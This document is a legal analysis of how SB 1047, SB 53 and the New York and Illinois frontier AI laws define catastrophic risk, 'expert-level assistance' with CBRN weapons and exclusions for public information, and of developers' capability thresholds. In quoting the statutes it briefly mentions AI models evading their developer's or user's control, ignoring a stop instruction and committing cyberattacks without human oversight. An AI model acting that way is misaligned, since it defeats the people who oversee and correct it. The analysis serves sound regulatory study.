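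The amendments that Wiener's side announced on 15 August added the ordinary person to the bill. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. For the exclusion to apply, information now had to be accessible by an ordinary person, "not only by people with highly specialized skills". Calvin wrote that, under the amendment, a weapon based on the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would be a critical harm. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists amended texts of 19 and 22 August, so the phrase most likely entered the printed bill on the 19th. The 22 August text words the exclusion as the Legislature passed it a week later.

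Two other changes came between June and late August. The final exclusion rules out covered models as sources, which partly answers the committee's worry about information that began with another AI. The bill's wording also changed from "enabled" to "materially enabled", which Calvin connected to ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If a malicious actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, the developer would not have materially enabled the harm. The difference the model made, which the committee had taken out of the definition in June, therefore mattered again by August as a question of causation.

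### Finding a text and understanding it

"Accessible" could mean that an ordinary person can find the information, or that the person can both find and understand it. An open-access virology paper is accessible only in the first sense, because anyone with a browser can download it but an ordinary person could not understand it.

The wording favours the first reading, because "publicly accessible" normally describes where something is and who may access it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned walkthrough of the bill, also supports this reading. It says the exclusion leaves only "marginal risks" in scope, as opposed to bioweapon cookbooks that are "easily googleable", which treats the exclusion as a test of how hard something is to look up.

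Calvin's contrast with "highly specialized skills" and the drafting history both point to the second reading. Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the June text already had "publicly accessible", so adding "ordinary person" should change the meaning. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the phrase would affect which information counts as accessible even if understanding is irrelevant. Some papers are behind subscriptions that only universities buy, and others can be found only by someone who knows which specialist database to search and what to type into it.

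The bill also told courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Since the purpose was to prevent catastrophes, this would have favoured narrow exclusions, and so the reading that requires understanding. Calvin's memo is clear, but it would have helped less than that suggests, because California courts give little weight to a sponsor's explanation unless it went before the legislators as a body. Courts commonly use committee analyses as evidence of what the Legislature meant, but the only one that discusses the exclusion in detail was written before the bill referred to an "ordinary person".

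A better approach is to ask what information the model put out. If a user asks for a passage from an open-access paper and the model reproduces it, the information is the passage, which anyone who can find the paper can also find. If the model reads ten papers, discards three as unreliable and explains the rest in plain language, the information is that explanation, which may not exist anywhere else. This reading fits the wording of the clause, which refers to the information that a model "outputs", and Calvin's example, which concerns synthesis. Under this approach, a specialist journal counts as a source if an ordinary person could reasonably locate and open it, but only for the text it contains.

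The approach is hard to apply because almost any answer a chatbot writes is a new arrangement of words. A developer would have to argue that its model's explanation gave the same information as an existing one in different wording, and SB 1047 offered no guidance on how close the match had to be.

The point also came up among the bill's supporters. In *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao wrote that cases where a model provides information that was publicly accessible anyway "don't count". A commenter quoted the ordinary-person clause and replied that, under the current text, developers could be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person could not reach. The commenter was right about the text. Gao's sentence accurately describes the June version but only partly describes the August version, because some public information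 is beyond an ordinary person's reach. Losing the exclusion would not by itself have made a developer liable, because the Attorney General would still have had to prove that the model caused or materially enabled the harm and that the developer had breached one of its duties.

### Smaller models as sources

Covered models and their derivatives did not count as sources under the exclusion, but any other AI could. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power required for coverage. Read literally, the exclusion therefore applied to a covered model's help if an ordinary person could get the same help from one of those models.

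A lawyer could reply that a chatbot's answer is not "publicly accessible" in the way a web page is, because it exists only once somebody asks the right question. But the drafters excluded covered models as sources, which would have been unnecessary if a chatbot's answers could never count as accessible information.

On the literal reading, the baseline rises whenever cheaper models improve or computing gets cheaper. The committee pointed out that a model of 10^26 operations might one day cost less than $100 million to train, and that only the Legislature could then lower the cost threshold. Every model that dropped out of coverage in this way would become a permitted source. The exclusion would have grown fastest where small models caught up quickest. That may be reasonable if the aim is to regulate only what the largest models add, but it means the law would treat the ordinary person of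 2026 as knowing far more than the ordinary person of 2024, even if people had learned nothing new.

The definition of a derivative leaves further gaps. A derivative is a copy of a covered model, so the term excludes a smaller model trained from scratch on a covered model's answers. That smaller model could then serve as an outside source for the knowledge it had absorbed. The bill's wording covers copies that someone has trained further where the extra computing cost more than $10 million, which seems to leave out cheaper modifications. A court might have avoided that result by treating the modified copy as still a covered model. The text also does not settle whether a covered model's answer counts as information from another source once a user posts it on a website.

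SB 53, which drops the ordinary person, closes most of these gaps by ruling out every foundation model as a source.

### Two wrongdoers

Suppose a lay person uses a covered model to turn specialist knowledge into help they can act on, and a mass-casualty attack follows. Because an ordinary person could not reasonably have found that help elsewhere, the exclusion does not apply and the harm stays in scope.

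If the user is a specialist and the model supplies only what specialists in the field already know, the exclusion does not protect the developer, even though the model taught the user nothing. The exclusion covers only information that an ordinary person could get, and an ordinary person could not get this. Whether the harm counts then depends on whether the model "materially enabled" it.

The walkthrough's account of causation is useful at this point. It predicts that judges deciding whether the developer's conduct materially enabled a harm will often look for a "but-for cause", and ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. In an actual case the answer might come from chat logs showing where the person was stuck. Without such evidence, the chances of success with and without the model give an estimate. If a person would have made the attempt in any case, and the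 model never turns a success into a failure, the share of successes that are due to the model is:

share = (P(with the model) − P(at the baseline)) / P(with the model)

The table applies this to the hypothetical people from the start of this report. For the specialist who tries a harder task, it uses an invented rise from 5% to 20%. In each case, the model gives help that an ordinary person could not find.

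| Wrongdoer | Baseline | With the model | Share due to the model | Ordinary-person exclusion | "Materially enabled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 0.1% | 2% | 95% | Does not apply | Almost certainly |
| Science graduate from another field | 20% | 50% | 60% | Does not apply | Probably |
| Specialist told what specialists know | 90% | 90% | 0% | Does not apply | No |
| Specialist attempting a harder task | 5% | 20% | 75% | Does not apply | Probably |

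"Materially enabled" therefore excludes the specialist who learns nothing from the model and includes the specialist whom it helps to do something new. The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose the model raises a specialist's chance of success from 60% to 70%. Ten percentage points is a large gain for a mass-casualty weapon, and five times the lay person's gain in the table, but only one success in seven is due to the model. Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and on that standard a court could not find that the specialist would have failed without the model unless the model had at least doubled the chance of success. American courts have used a similar doubling rule in toxic-substance cases, where nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway.

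Under a but-for causation test, SB 1047 would have covered help to novices more readily than help to specialists, although it named no recipient and so looks neutral between them. A strict causation test applied after the event depends on the ratio between the success rates with and without the model's help, and that ratio is largest for people who started with almost no chance. The difference between the two rates is a better guide to expected harm.

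A judge could have read the bill less strictly. "Materially enabled" could cover a contribution that made a plot faster or less likely to be discovered, even if the plot might have succeeded anyway. The bill also lists "caused" separately, which suggests that enabling is something less. On that reading, the specialist at 70% stays in scope, and perhaps one at 90% who saved six months of reading does too. The walkthrough says only that judges will "often" look for a but-for cause.

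The release ban would have applied before anyone had misused the model, so a developer judging whether the risk was unreasonable would have had to consider everyone who might plausibly use it. Nothing in the bill would have let a developer test only with novices.

The two parts of the definition overlap only partly. If a wrongdoer could easily have found the information elsewhere and would have done so, the model made no difference, so the harm was not "materially enabled" and the exclusion is unnecessary. The exclusion matters when the wrongdoer could have found the information but would never have looked. The model may then be a real cause of the harm, but the exclusion still excuses the developer because an ordinary person could have found the information.

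### Hypothetical persons in court

Judges have long compared people's conduct with that of an imaginary person, the best known being the reasonable person of negligence law. In an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack so badly that it caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. This standard is the same for everyone, whatever their abilities, except that courts adjust it for professionals, so they compare a surgeon with a competent surgeon.

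SB 1047 also relied on the reasonable person. Developers had to take "reasonable care", which the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. It explains "unreasonable risk" in the same way. The bill's text, as reproduced by LegiPlex, lists considerations to help courts assess reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but it has no such list for the ordinary person.

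The reasonable person sets a standard of conduct, which a jury can apply by asking what someone ought to have done, while the ordinary person of SB 1047 is a test of what people can obtain, which is a question of fact. A closer parallel is in patent law, where an invention is not new if somebody has already published it. American courts treat a document as published if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could find it with reasonable diligence. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that a single doctoral thesis, catalogued in one German university library, met that test.

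The same thesis would hardly have been accessible to SB 1047's ordinary person. The comparison shows that courts can decide whether information was available to an imaginary reader, but that the answer depends heavily on how much skill they assume that reader has. Patent law defines the skill by reference to a field, while SB 1047 specified it only with the word "ordinary".

### The case for the standard

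The best reason for using the ordinary person as the standard is that it draws the line where most people would expect it. A company should not be held responsible for a disaster because its model repeated an encyclopaedia entry, and the exclusion protects it in that case. But the company should still be responsible if it finds afterwards that each fact its model supplied had appeared in some journal, a defence it could have tried under the June text. Juries are unusually well placed to apply the standard because they are made up of ordinary people who know what they could find in an evening online.

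The ordinary person standard also has an advantage over the American order's non-expert standard. It does not depend on the recipient's skill, so a developer cannot avoid the bill by showing that only trained people benefited. A court does not have to decide whether the lead scientists of Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, or a virologist with no weapons experience, count as experts. It asks only what a member of the public could have found and then whether the model helped.

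The developer would probably have had to prove that the exclusion applied. Courts generally put that burden on the party that relies on an exception, and a company can document what its model adds to a web search more easily than the state can. The bill would already have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them.

### Objections

Ordinary people cannot write malware, so if "accessible" includes understanding, nearly all working attack code is beyond them, as is most university-level chemistry and biology. On that reading, SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information would protect no model good enough to be useful. If "accessible" means only that an ordinary person could find the information, the exclusion would cover the large amount of malware available online, but not a version tailored to a particular target. Critics can fairly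 conclude that the exclusion would have spared developers very little.

Even so, the bill did not necessarily cover nearly every capable model. For cyberattacks, the model had to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, the target had to be critical infrastructure, and the result had to be mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model also had to have materially enabled that result, and the bill banned release only if there was an unreasonable risk of it. A coding assistant that helps with ordinary programming would fall far short of these requirements. But the exclusion did not apply to skilled tasks, so developers would have had to rely on the terms "materially enabled" and "unreasonable risk", which the bill did not define.

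Someone more worried about weapons could object that the exclusion is too generous. It treats a fact as harmless if a person could have found it, and ignores people who would have given up, or never started, without a patient assistant to find it for them. Sandbrink warned about the extra attempts this help could lead to. The Assembly committee's comparison with Section 230 reflects a related concern, since a website hosting a document does not answer follow-up questions about it.

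Some of the uncertainty might have been temporary. The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks each year, starting by January 2027. A board that included an expert in CBRN weapons would have had to approve it. The agency could have used the guidance to explain what an ordinary person can be expected to find, and whether that person is assumed to have a chatbot.

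## Expert-level assistance in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a working group on frontier models, and Senator Wiener drew on its June 2025 report for a narrower bill, SB 53. The new law dropped SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person and did not replace it with another reference actor. California, New York and Illinois now use SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" in their laws, but none of them defines it.

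### The definition of catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The risk is that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to harm.
3. The harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses of over $1 billion.
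4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 35 would be enough. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. Only the weapons clause of the fifth condition concerns help to a person. The other two clauses concern what a model does without supervision or against instructions.

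In the statutes, expert-level help with a weapon must happen within the incident that causes the deaths or damage. Some summaries, such as law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), list the help alongside the casualty and damage figures, as if either would be enough. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the requirement correctly for California, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* for Illinois.

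The mistaken reading would also have odd results. Evading a user's control is on the same list, so a chatbot that ignored one instruction to stop would pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody was harmed.

On the correct reading, a risk is catastrophic under the weapons clause only if the potential harm is large enough and the model's help is expert-level. Flawless specialist advice to a poisoner who could harm a dozen people at most doesn't meet the definition because the harm is too small. If a model gives poor advice to a group that kills 60, the harm is large enough, but the weapons clause doesn't cover it because the help was not expert-level.

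### How the phrase entered the bill

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and its early definition of "critical risk" did not specify a level of assistance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyses the 27 March version, a critical risk was one that would result in the specified harm through "the creation and release" of a CBRN weapon. By 8 July, the bill had a separate definition of "dangerous capability" that included the phrase "expert-level assistance", as set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for a hearing on 16 July. Amendments on 5 September gave the definition its final wording, and the same committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covers them.

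| | 27 March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Critical risk" | "Catastrophic risk" involving a "dangerous capability" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Link to the harm | Will result in it | Will materially contribute to it | Will materially contribute to it |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harms that count together | No rule | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
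| Weapons clause | Creation and release of the weapon | Expert-level assistance in its creation or release | Expert-level assistance in its creation or release |
| Public information | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded if available in a substantially similar form |

The March definition described an event, and the July one described an ability of the model. The bill's purpose had changed by July, when it required developers to publish their testing procedures and results. The drafters may have brought in a capability because a company can test whether a model gives specialist help but can't test for an attack that hasn't happened, although the analyses do not say so.

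The September amendments merged the definition of "dangerous capability" into that of "catastrophic risk". The July text referred to a model's "capacity" to provide expert-level assistance, whereas the final text refers to an incident involving a model "doing" so. Developers still have to look for the capability, because the final law requires them to explain the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

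Two other changes narrowed the definition. The July version covered a model that would "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final version covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The final version also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which probably means that two connected attacks, a month apart and each injuring 30 people, no longer count together as one catastrophe. Cutting the casualty figure from 100 to 50 broadened the definition.

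The closest thing to an official reason for "expert-level" comes from the Assembly committee's staff, who wrote in both analyses that each of the listed capabilities "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. On their account, the model replaces an expert whom the user would otherwise have needed. They contrasted a search engine that points someone towards information about dangerous pathogens with a model that synthesises the information and guides the user.

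The staff's explanation is helpful but limited. They applied it to the whole list, including a model that escapes its developer's control, where it makes little sense to ask what an expert would have needed to know. It also fits poorly with their concern about novices, because the text they were explaining compares a model's help with an expert's. Most of their evidence was about beginners. They cited a classroom exercise in which chatbots helped students without specialised training, and the July analysis quoted OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

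In the transcript of the September hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), no speaker discusses what "expert-level" means. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. When the vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked for the worst scenario, Wiener mentioned CBRN weapons and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid. Dixon then asked about malicious actors, and Wiener replied that developers can design models in ways that make them harder to use for terrible purposes. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

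### Three readings of "expert-level assistance"

"Expert-level assistance" could mean at least three things: help as good as a specialist adviser would give, whoever receives it; help that lifts the recipient to a specialist's level of performance; or help good enough to be of real use to a specialist.

Ordinary English doesn't immediately rule out any of these readings. A graduate-level textbook is a book for graduates, which supports the usefulness reading. Professional-level tennis is tennis as good as a professional's, whoever the opponent is, which supports the adviser reading. The tennis comparison is closer because assistance, like tennis, is something performed, and in SB 53 the model performs it.

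Three cases show what depends on the choice. The novice here has some school science but has never worked in a laboratory.

| Case | Adviser reading | Performance reading | Usefulness reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice given reliable basic guidance | Probably not expert-level | Not expert-level | Not expert-level |
| Graduate given specialist troubleshooting | Expert-level | Expert-level only if the graduate then performs like a specialist | Expert-level if a specialist could get stuck at the same point |
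| Specialist given faster routine work | Expert-level only if the routine work itself takes a specialist | Not expert-level, since the specialist's performance was already there | Expert-level if saving time is a real use |

The adviser reading is hardest to apply when a novice asks the question. It makes more sense to ask whether producing the answer required a specialist. Basic guidance would not meet that test, because a good teaching assistant could have produced it. The staff's remark about expert-level knowledge also supports this test. One could argue instead that any correct answer to a beginner's question is as good as a specialist's, since a specialist would also give a basic answer, but then "expert-level" would exclude only mistakes.

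A model may help a novice over months, flagging results that look wrong and choosing what the novice should learn next, as a specialist mentor does. That help could be expert-level as a whole even if no single reply is, and a developer that grades its model one answer at a time would miss this.

On the performance reading, the model's help to the graduate in the earlier hypothetical would not be expert-level, because the graduate reaches only 50% with the model, well short of the specialist's 90%. This would be so even though the model provides an uplift of 30 percentage points. That result would be hard to defend in a law about catastrophes, and the wording doesn't require it, since the weapons clause doesn't mention how well the recipient does. The statute addresses results in the condition on material contribution.

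The usefulness reading gives most weight to skilled actors, and it alone clearly covers help that saves a specialist time on routine tasks. It would be the natural meaning of "assistance to experts", but the law doesn't use that phrase. It would also exclude a model that does for a graduate what any specialist could do, because a specialist doesn't need such help. The staff's example involves exactly that kind of substitution.

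The adviser reading therefore fits the text and its history best. Under this reading, advice that a knowledgeable colleague would give on a hard problem is expert-level help even when the person asking is also an expert. The reading excludes routine help to specialists, such as a summary of papers that a trained assistant could have written.

This reading still needs an expert for comparison, and SB 53 does not say what the expert is an expert in. The term "non-experts" in Biden's order raises the reverse problem. A model could match a working microbiologist by giving sound advice on general laboratory problems. Matching one of the few people with experience of the weapon itself would be much harder, and a company would struggle to find such a person for the comparison.

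### Measuring the help and measuring the difference

The uplift formula compares one person in two situations, with the model and without it. Read as a test of advice, the weapons clause compares two advisers:

quality of the model's help ≥ quality of a specialist's help

SB 53 compares a model's assistance with an expert's and specifies neither a recipient nor a baseline, so the result doesn't change when search engines improve or when the user has a doctorate. SB 1047's abandoned "hazardous capability" test and Biden's non-expert clause were relative because they depended on how much easier the model made things. SB 53 is closer to an absolute standard, but not fully absolute, because specialists' knowledge grows over time.

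An expert-level standard is easier for developers to test. A company can have specialists grade its model's answers alongside answers from other specialists, without knowing which are which. That is quicker and cheaper than watching novices attempt laboratory work for weeks, and it doesn't require guessing who the attackers will be. A developer also can't dismiss a high score by arguing that only trained people could use the advice.

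The phrase "materially contribute" brings back the comparison with what would happen without the model. If a specialist would succeed 90% of the time with or without the model, its advice may be excellent but doesn't raise the chance of deaths, so a developer could reasonably say that the model's contribution isn't material.

But "contribute" is weaker than SB 1047's "enabled". If three people can push a broken-down car up a hill, a fourth who joins them still contributes. Raising a specialist's chance of success from 60% to 70% would probably not be enough under a but-for test, but it could count as a contribution. A developer applying SB 53 also assesses future risk across everyone who might use the model, and doesn't have to prove what made the difference in one attack.

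Read literally, the law doesn't require the expert-level assistance to be the help that contributed to the deaths. It would cover an incident in which the model gave expert-level advice on a minor step and simple but decisive advice on another, because the model provided expert-level assistance and its deployment contributed to the deaths. A court might insist on a closer connection, but the text doesn't state one.

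The most serious objection to the standard is that a model can be dangerous without being as good as an expert. In the earlier hypothetical, a lay person's chance of success rose from 0.1% to 2%. If a model could produce that rise by being a patient and reliable tutor, its help might never reach expert level, in which case the weapons clause would not apply however many people received it.

A defender could answer that nobody can make a weapon that kills or injures more than 50 people with only beginner-level guidance. The Assembly staff seem to have assumed this. But the claim is empirical, and it may be truer of some of the four kinds of weapon than of others.

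The standard could also become too easy to meet. In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI's o3 model had exceeded human experts in some tests of programming and reasoning. Once every frontier model gives specialist-quality advice on the relevant science, the phrase "expert-level assistance" will no longer distinguish one model from another. Distinguishing them will then depend on the conditions on contribution and casualties, which again raises the question of how much difference a model makes, and to whom.

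### Information in a substantially similar form

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. Unlike SB 1047's exclusion, this one doesn't refer to a person. It compares one piece of information with another.

The staff listed the exclusion among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. It also roughly fits the working group's advice, which they quoted, that policymakers should focus on "marginal risk", meaning whether models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The fit is rough because the exclusion depends only on whether similar text is publicly available and does not account for how much a search engine's help varies with who uses it and how well.

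SB 53's exclusion is more generous to developers than SB 1047's in one respect. If a model reproduces a passage from an obscure paper that is free to download but that only a specialist would know to look for, SB 53's exclusion applies because the passage is publicly accessible in the same form. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to argue that an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained it.

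SB 1047 left open whether a model's clear explanation of scattered papers counted as new information. SB 53 is stricter, because its exclusion for publicly available information covers such an explanation only if someone else has published a similar one. Rewriting a technical paper in plain language also changes its form, perhaps enough to put the result outside the exclusion. Novices gain most from this kind of rewriting, so the exclusion protects their potential victims better than one would expect from a rule that doesn't mention who receives the information.

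Of the three cases above, the novice's basic guidance is the most likely to be excluded, because textbooks and manuals contain much the same information. The graduate's troubleshooting is the least likely, because no published source discusses what went wrong in that person's experiment. For the specialist, the exclusion could cover a standard table of values that the model looked up, but not a calculation it did for the specialist's own project.

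American lawyers know the phrase "substantially similar" from copyright cases, in which judges and juries compare two works to decide whether one copied protected parts of the other. Those cases show that people can apply such a test but often disagree about the result. They offer limited help here because copyright doesn't protect facts, which are what matter in SB 53.

No foundation model, even a small or old one, can count as an outside source, which closes the gap SB 1047 left for cheaper models. But the law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A tool trained only on protein sequences might not qualify, so its published results could count as an outside source. Like SB 1047, the law leaves open whether a chatbot's answer becomes an outside source once somebody posts it online.

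### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced its main article. The weapons clause and the information exclusion in the amending text match California's word for word.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier engrossed version has the same definition and exclusion, and Latham & Watkins describes the signed Act's definition in the same terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

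Lawyers' summaries are a poor substitute for the bills here. Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the three definitions virtually identical, but it shortens the weapons clause to "weapons assistance", which omits "expert-level", the one word that sets a standard. It also lists fraud among the crimes a model might commit unsupervised, whereas the Illinois bill refers to theft, including theft by false pretense, which is narrower than fraud.

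The laws differ more in the duties around the definition than in the definition itself. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and other safety practices, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that merely repeats the words "expert-level assistance" in its framework might satisfy California's law but would have a harder time satisfying New York's, because a detailed account of a threshold should include what the company is comparing its model with.

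Illinois adds outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act's framework and transparency rules. Auditors will find it hard to judge whether a company has defined thresholds for catastrophic risk without interpreting the weapons clause. Until 2028, Illinois will rely mainly on incident reports and the transparency reports that accompany new models.

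Developers have good reason to use one reading of "expert-level assistance" in all three states. Crowell & Moring advises clients to run a single compliance programme for the three, since their core duties are similar enough to allow it. A court's interpretation in one state would not bind courts in the others, but the identical wording would make it persuasive.

### Who could settle the meaning

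By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies and models the law covers. The required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the phrase "expert-level assistance". The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a large developer by regulation, but the enacted law does not.

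New York and Illinois left more room for changes to their laws. From January 2028, the responsible office in New York's Department of Financial Services must produce an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's law also has a section on rulemaking authority. Illinois's emergency management agency must start similar reports by January 2029.

A judge might interpret "expert-level" sooner, because California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that adopted a narrow but defensible reading of "expert-level", said so publicly and tested for it would therefore have a strong defence. This favours developers while the meaning of the term is unsettled.

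The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a missing report. If an attacker used a frontier model and injured more than 50 people with a CBRN weapon, the developer would have 15 days from discovering a reportable incident to report it to the state. It would have to decide quickly from the chat logs whether the model's help had been expert-level, and investigators would likely read the same logs later.

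Employees have more freedom than their employers to read "expert-level assistance" broadly. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to be right about what "expert-level" means. The phrase could therefore come before a court even if no attack has occurred, for example in a dispute between a worried biosecurity tester and a company that thinks its model falls short of that level.

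## Separate thresholds for novices and experts in developers' own frameworks

SB 53 does not specify who the recipient of expert-level assistance must be, but it requires large developers to publish a description of the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies usually define these thresholds in terms of a reference actor, such as a science graduate or a well-funded team.

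A developer's best-known framework is not always the one with legal force. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and describes it as voluntary. To comply with SB 53, it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out capability tiers for CBRN and other risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to such compliance documents. The voluntary policy still matters here because Anthropic reports its findings on new models against that policy's thresholds.

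### Agreement about novices, less about experts

Several leading developers set separate thresholds for two kinds of actor. The lower threshold concerns people with little expertise who might use a model to make a known weapon, and the higher one concerns skilled or well-funded people who might use it to make a new and worse weapon. These thresholds roughly match the EU Code's distinction between lowering barriers to entry and increasing the potential harm.

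Companies agree more about novices than about experts. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, members' frameworks as of May 2025 contained variations on one core test of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, although several firms also tracked help to people with doctorates.

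The Forum did not settle how much help is "significant" or what baseline to use. It also warned that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles, such as gaining access to a laboratory. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

The non-experts in the companies' frameworks usually have more technical background than a lay person. OpenAI applies "novice" to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Both resemble the science graduate in the earlier hypothetical, who gained far more from the model than the lay person did.

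The table gives Anthropic's thresholds as of July 2026 and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as of December 2025. Amazon's and the Forum's date from May 2025.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower ("CB-1") | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the threshold itself; in 2025, online resources of 2023 | Known chemical or biological |
| Anthropic, higher ("CB-2") | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Novel chemical or biological, with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
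| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or a model working without human intervention | None | Novel and highly dangerous; for the autonomous model, also regulated biological agents |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Any CBRN threat with severe expected harm |
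| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Other public research and tools | Any CBRN |
| Frontier Model Forum consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Other available resources | Biological |

The baseline year affects the result. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so the same new model shows at least as much uplift by OpenAI's measure as by Anthropic's. The Forum sees a fixed year as protection against a rising baseline, which might make each new model look harmless beside its immediate predecessor. SB 1047's exclusion had that weakness. With a fixed year, however, it grows harder to find test subjects who work as people did in 2021.

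### Anthropic's change of wording in May 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold twice since adding it in March 2025. The original concerned uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the state programmes with threat actors in general, and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help such actors create and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

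Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 keeps its wording for this threshold. A model now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that holds back the development of novel weapons. Under the policy, this means that a well-resourced team could use the model to complete the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might, for example, have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists might be hundreds.

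The February wording identified a recipient and set the threshold by how much the model helped. The May wording grades the help by comparing the model with a specialist the team lacks. This resembles the adviser reading of "expert-level assistance" in SB 53, but the standard is much higher because the adviser is one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. The May wording still identifies a recipient, and the footnote describes the team more precisely than before. Anthropic's threshold now specifies a recipient, a baseline and a quality of help, while none of the statutes specifies all three.

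The new wording is narrower in one way. The 2025 version counted a model that substantially accelerated a state programme's existing work, but a model that saved an expert team years of effort without replacing a rare specialist would probably not count now. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called replacing scarce expertise a reasonable primary scenario but worried about considering only that path. The new wording is also wider in another way, because the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

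Anthropic (2026) says in its update log that the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the change, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing. A passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the new wording as a clarification and says that the company's earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

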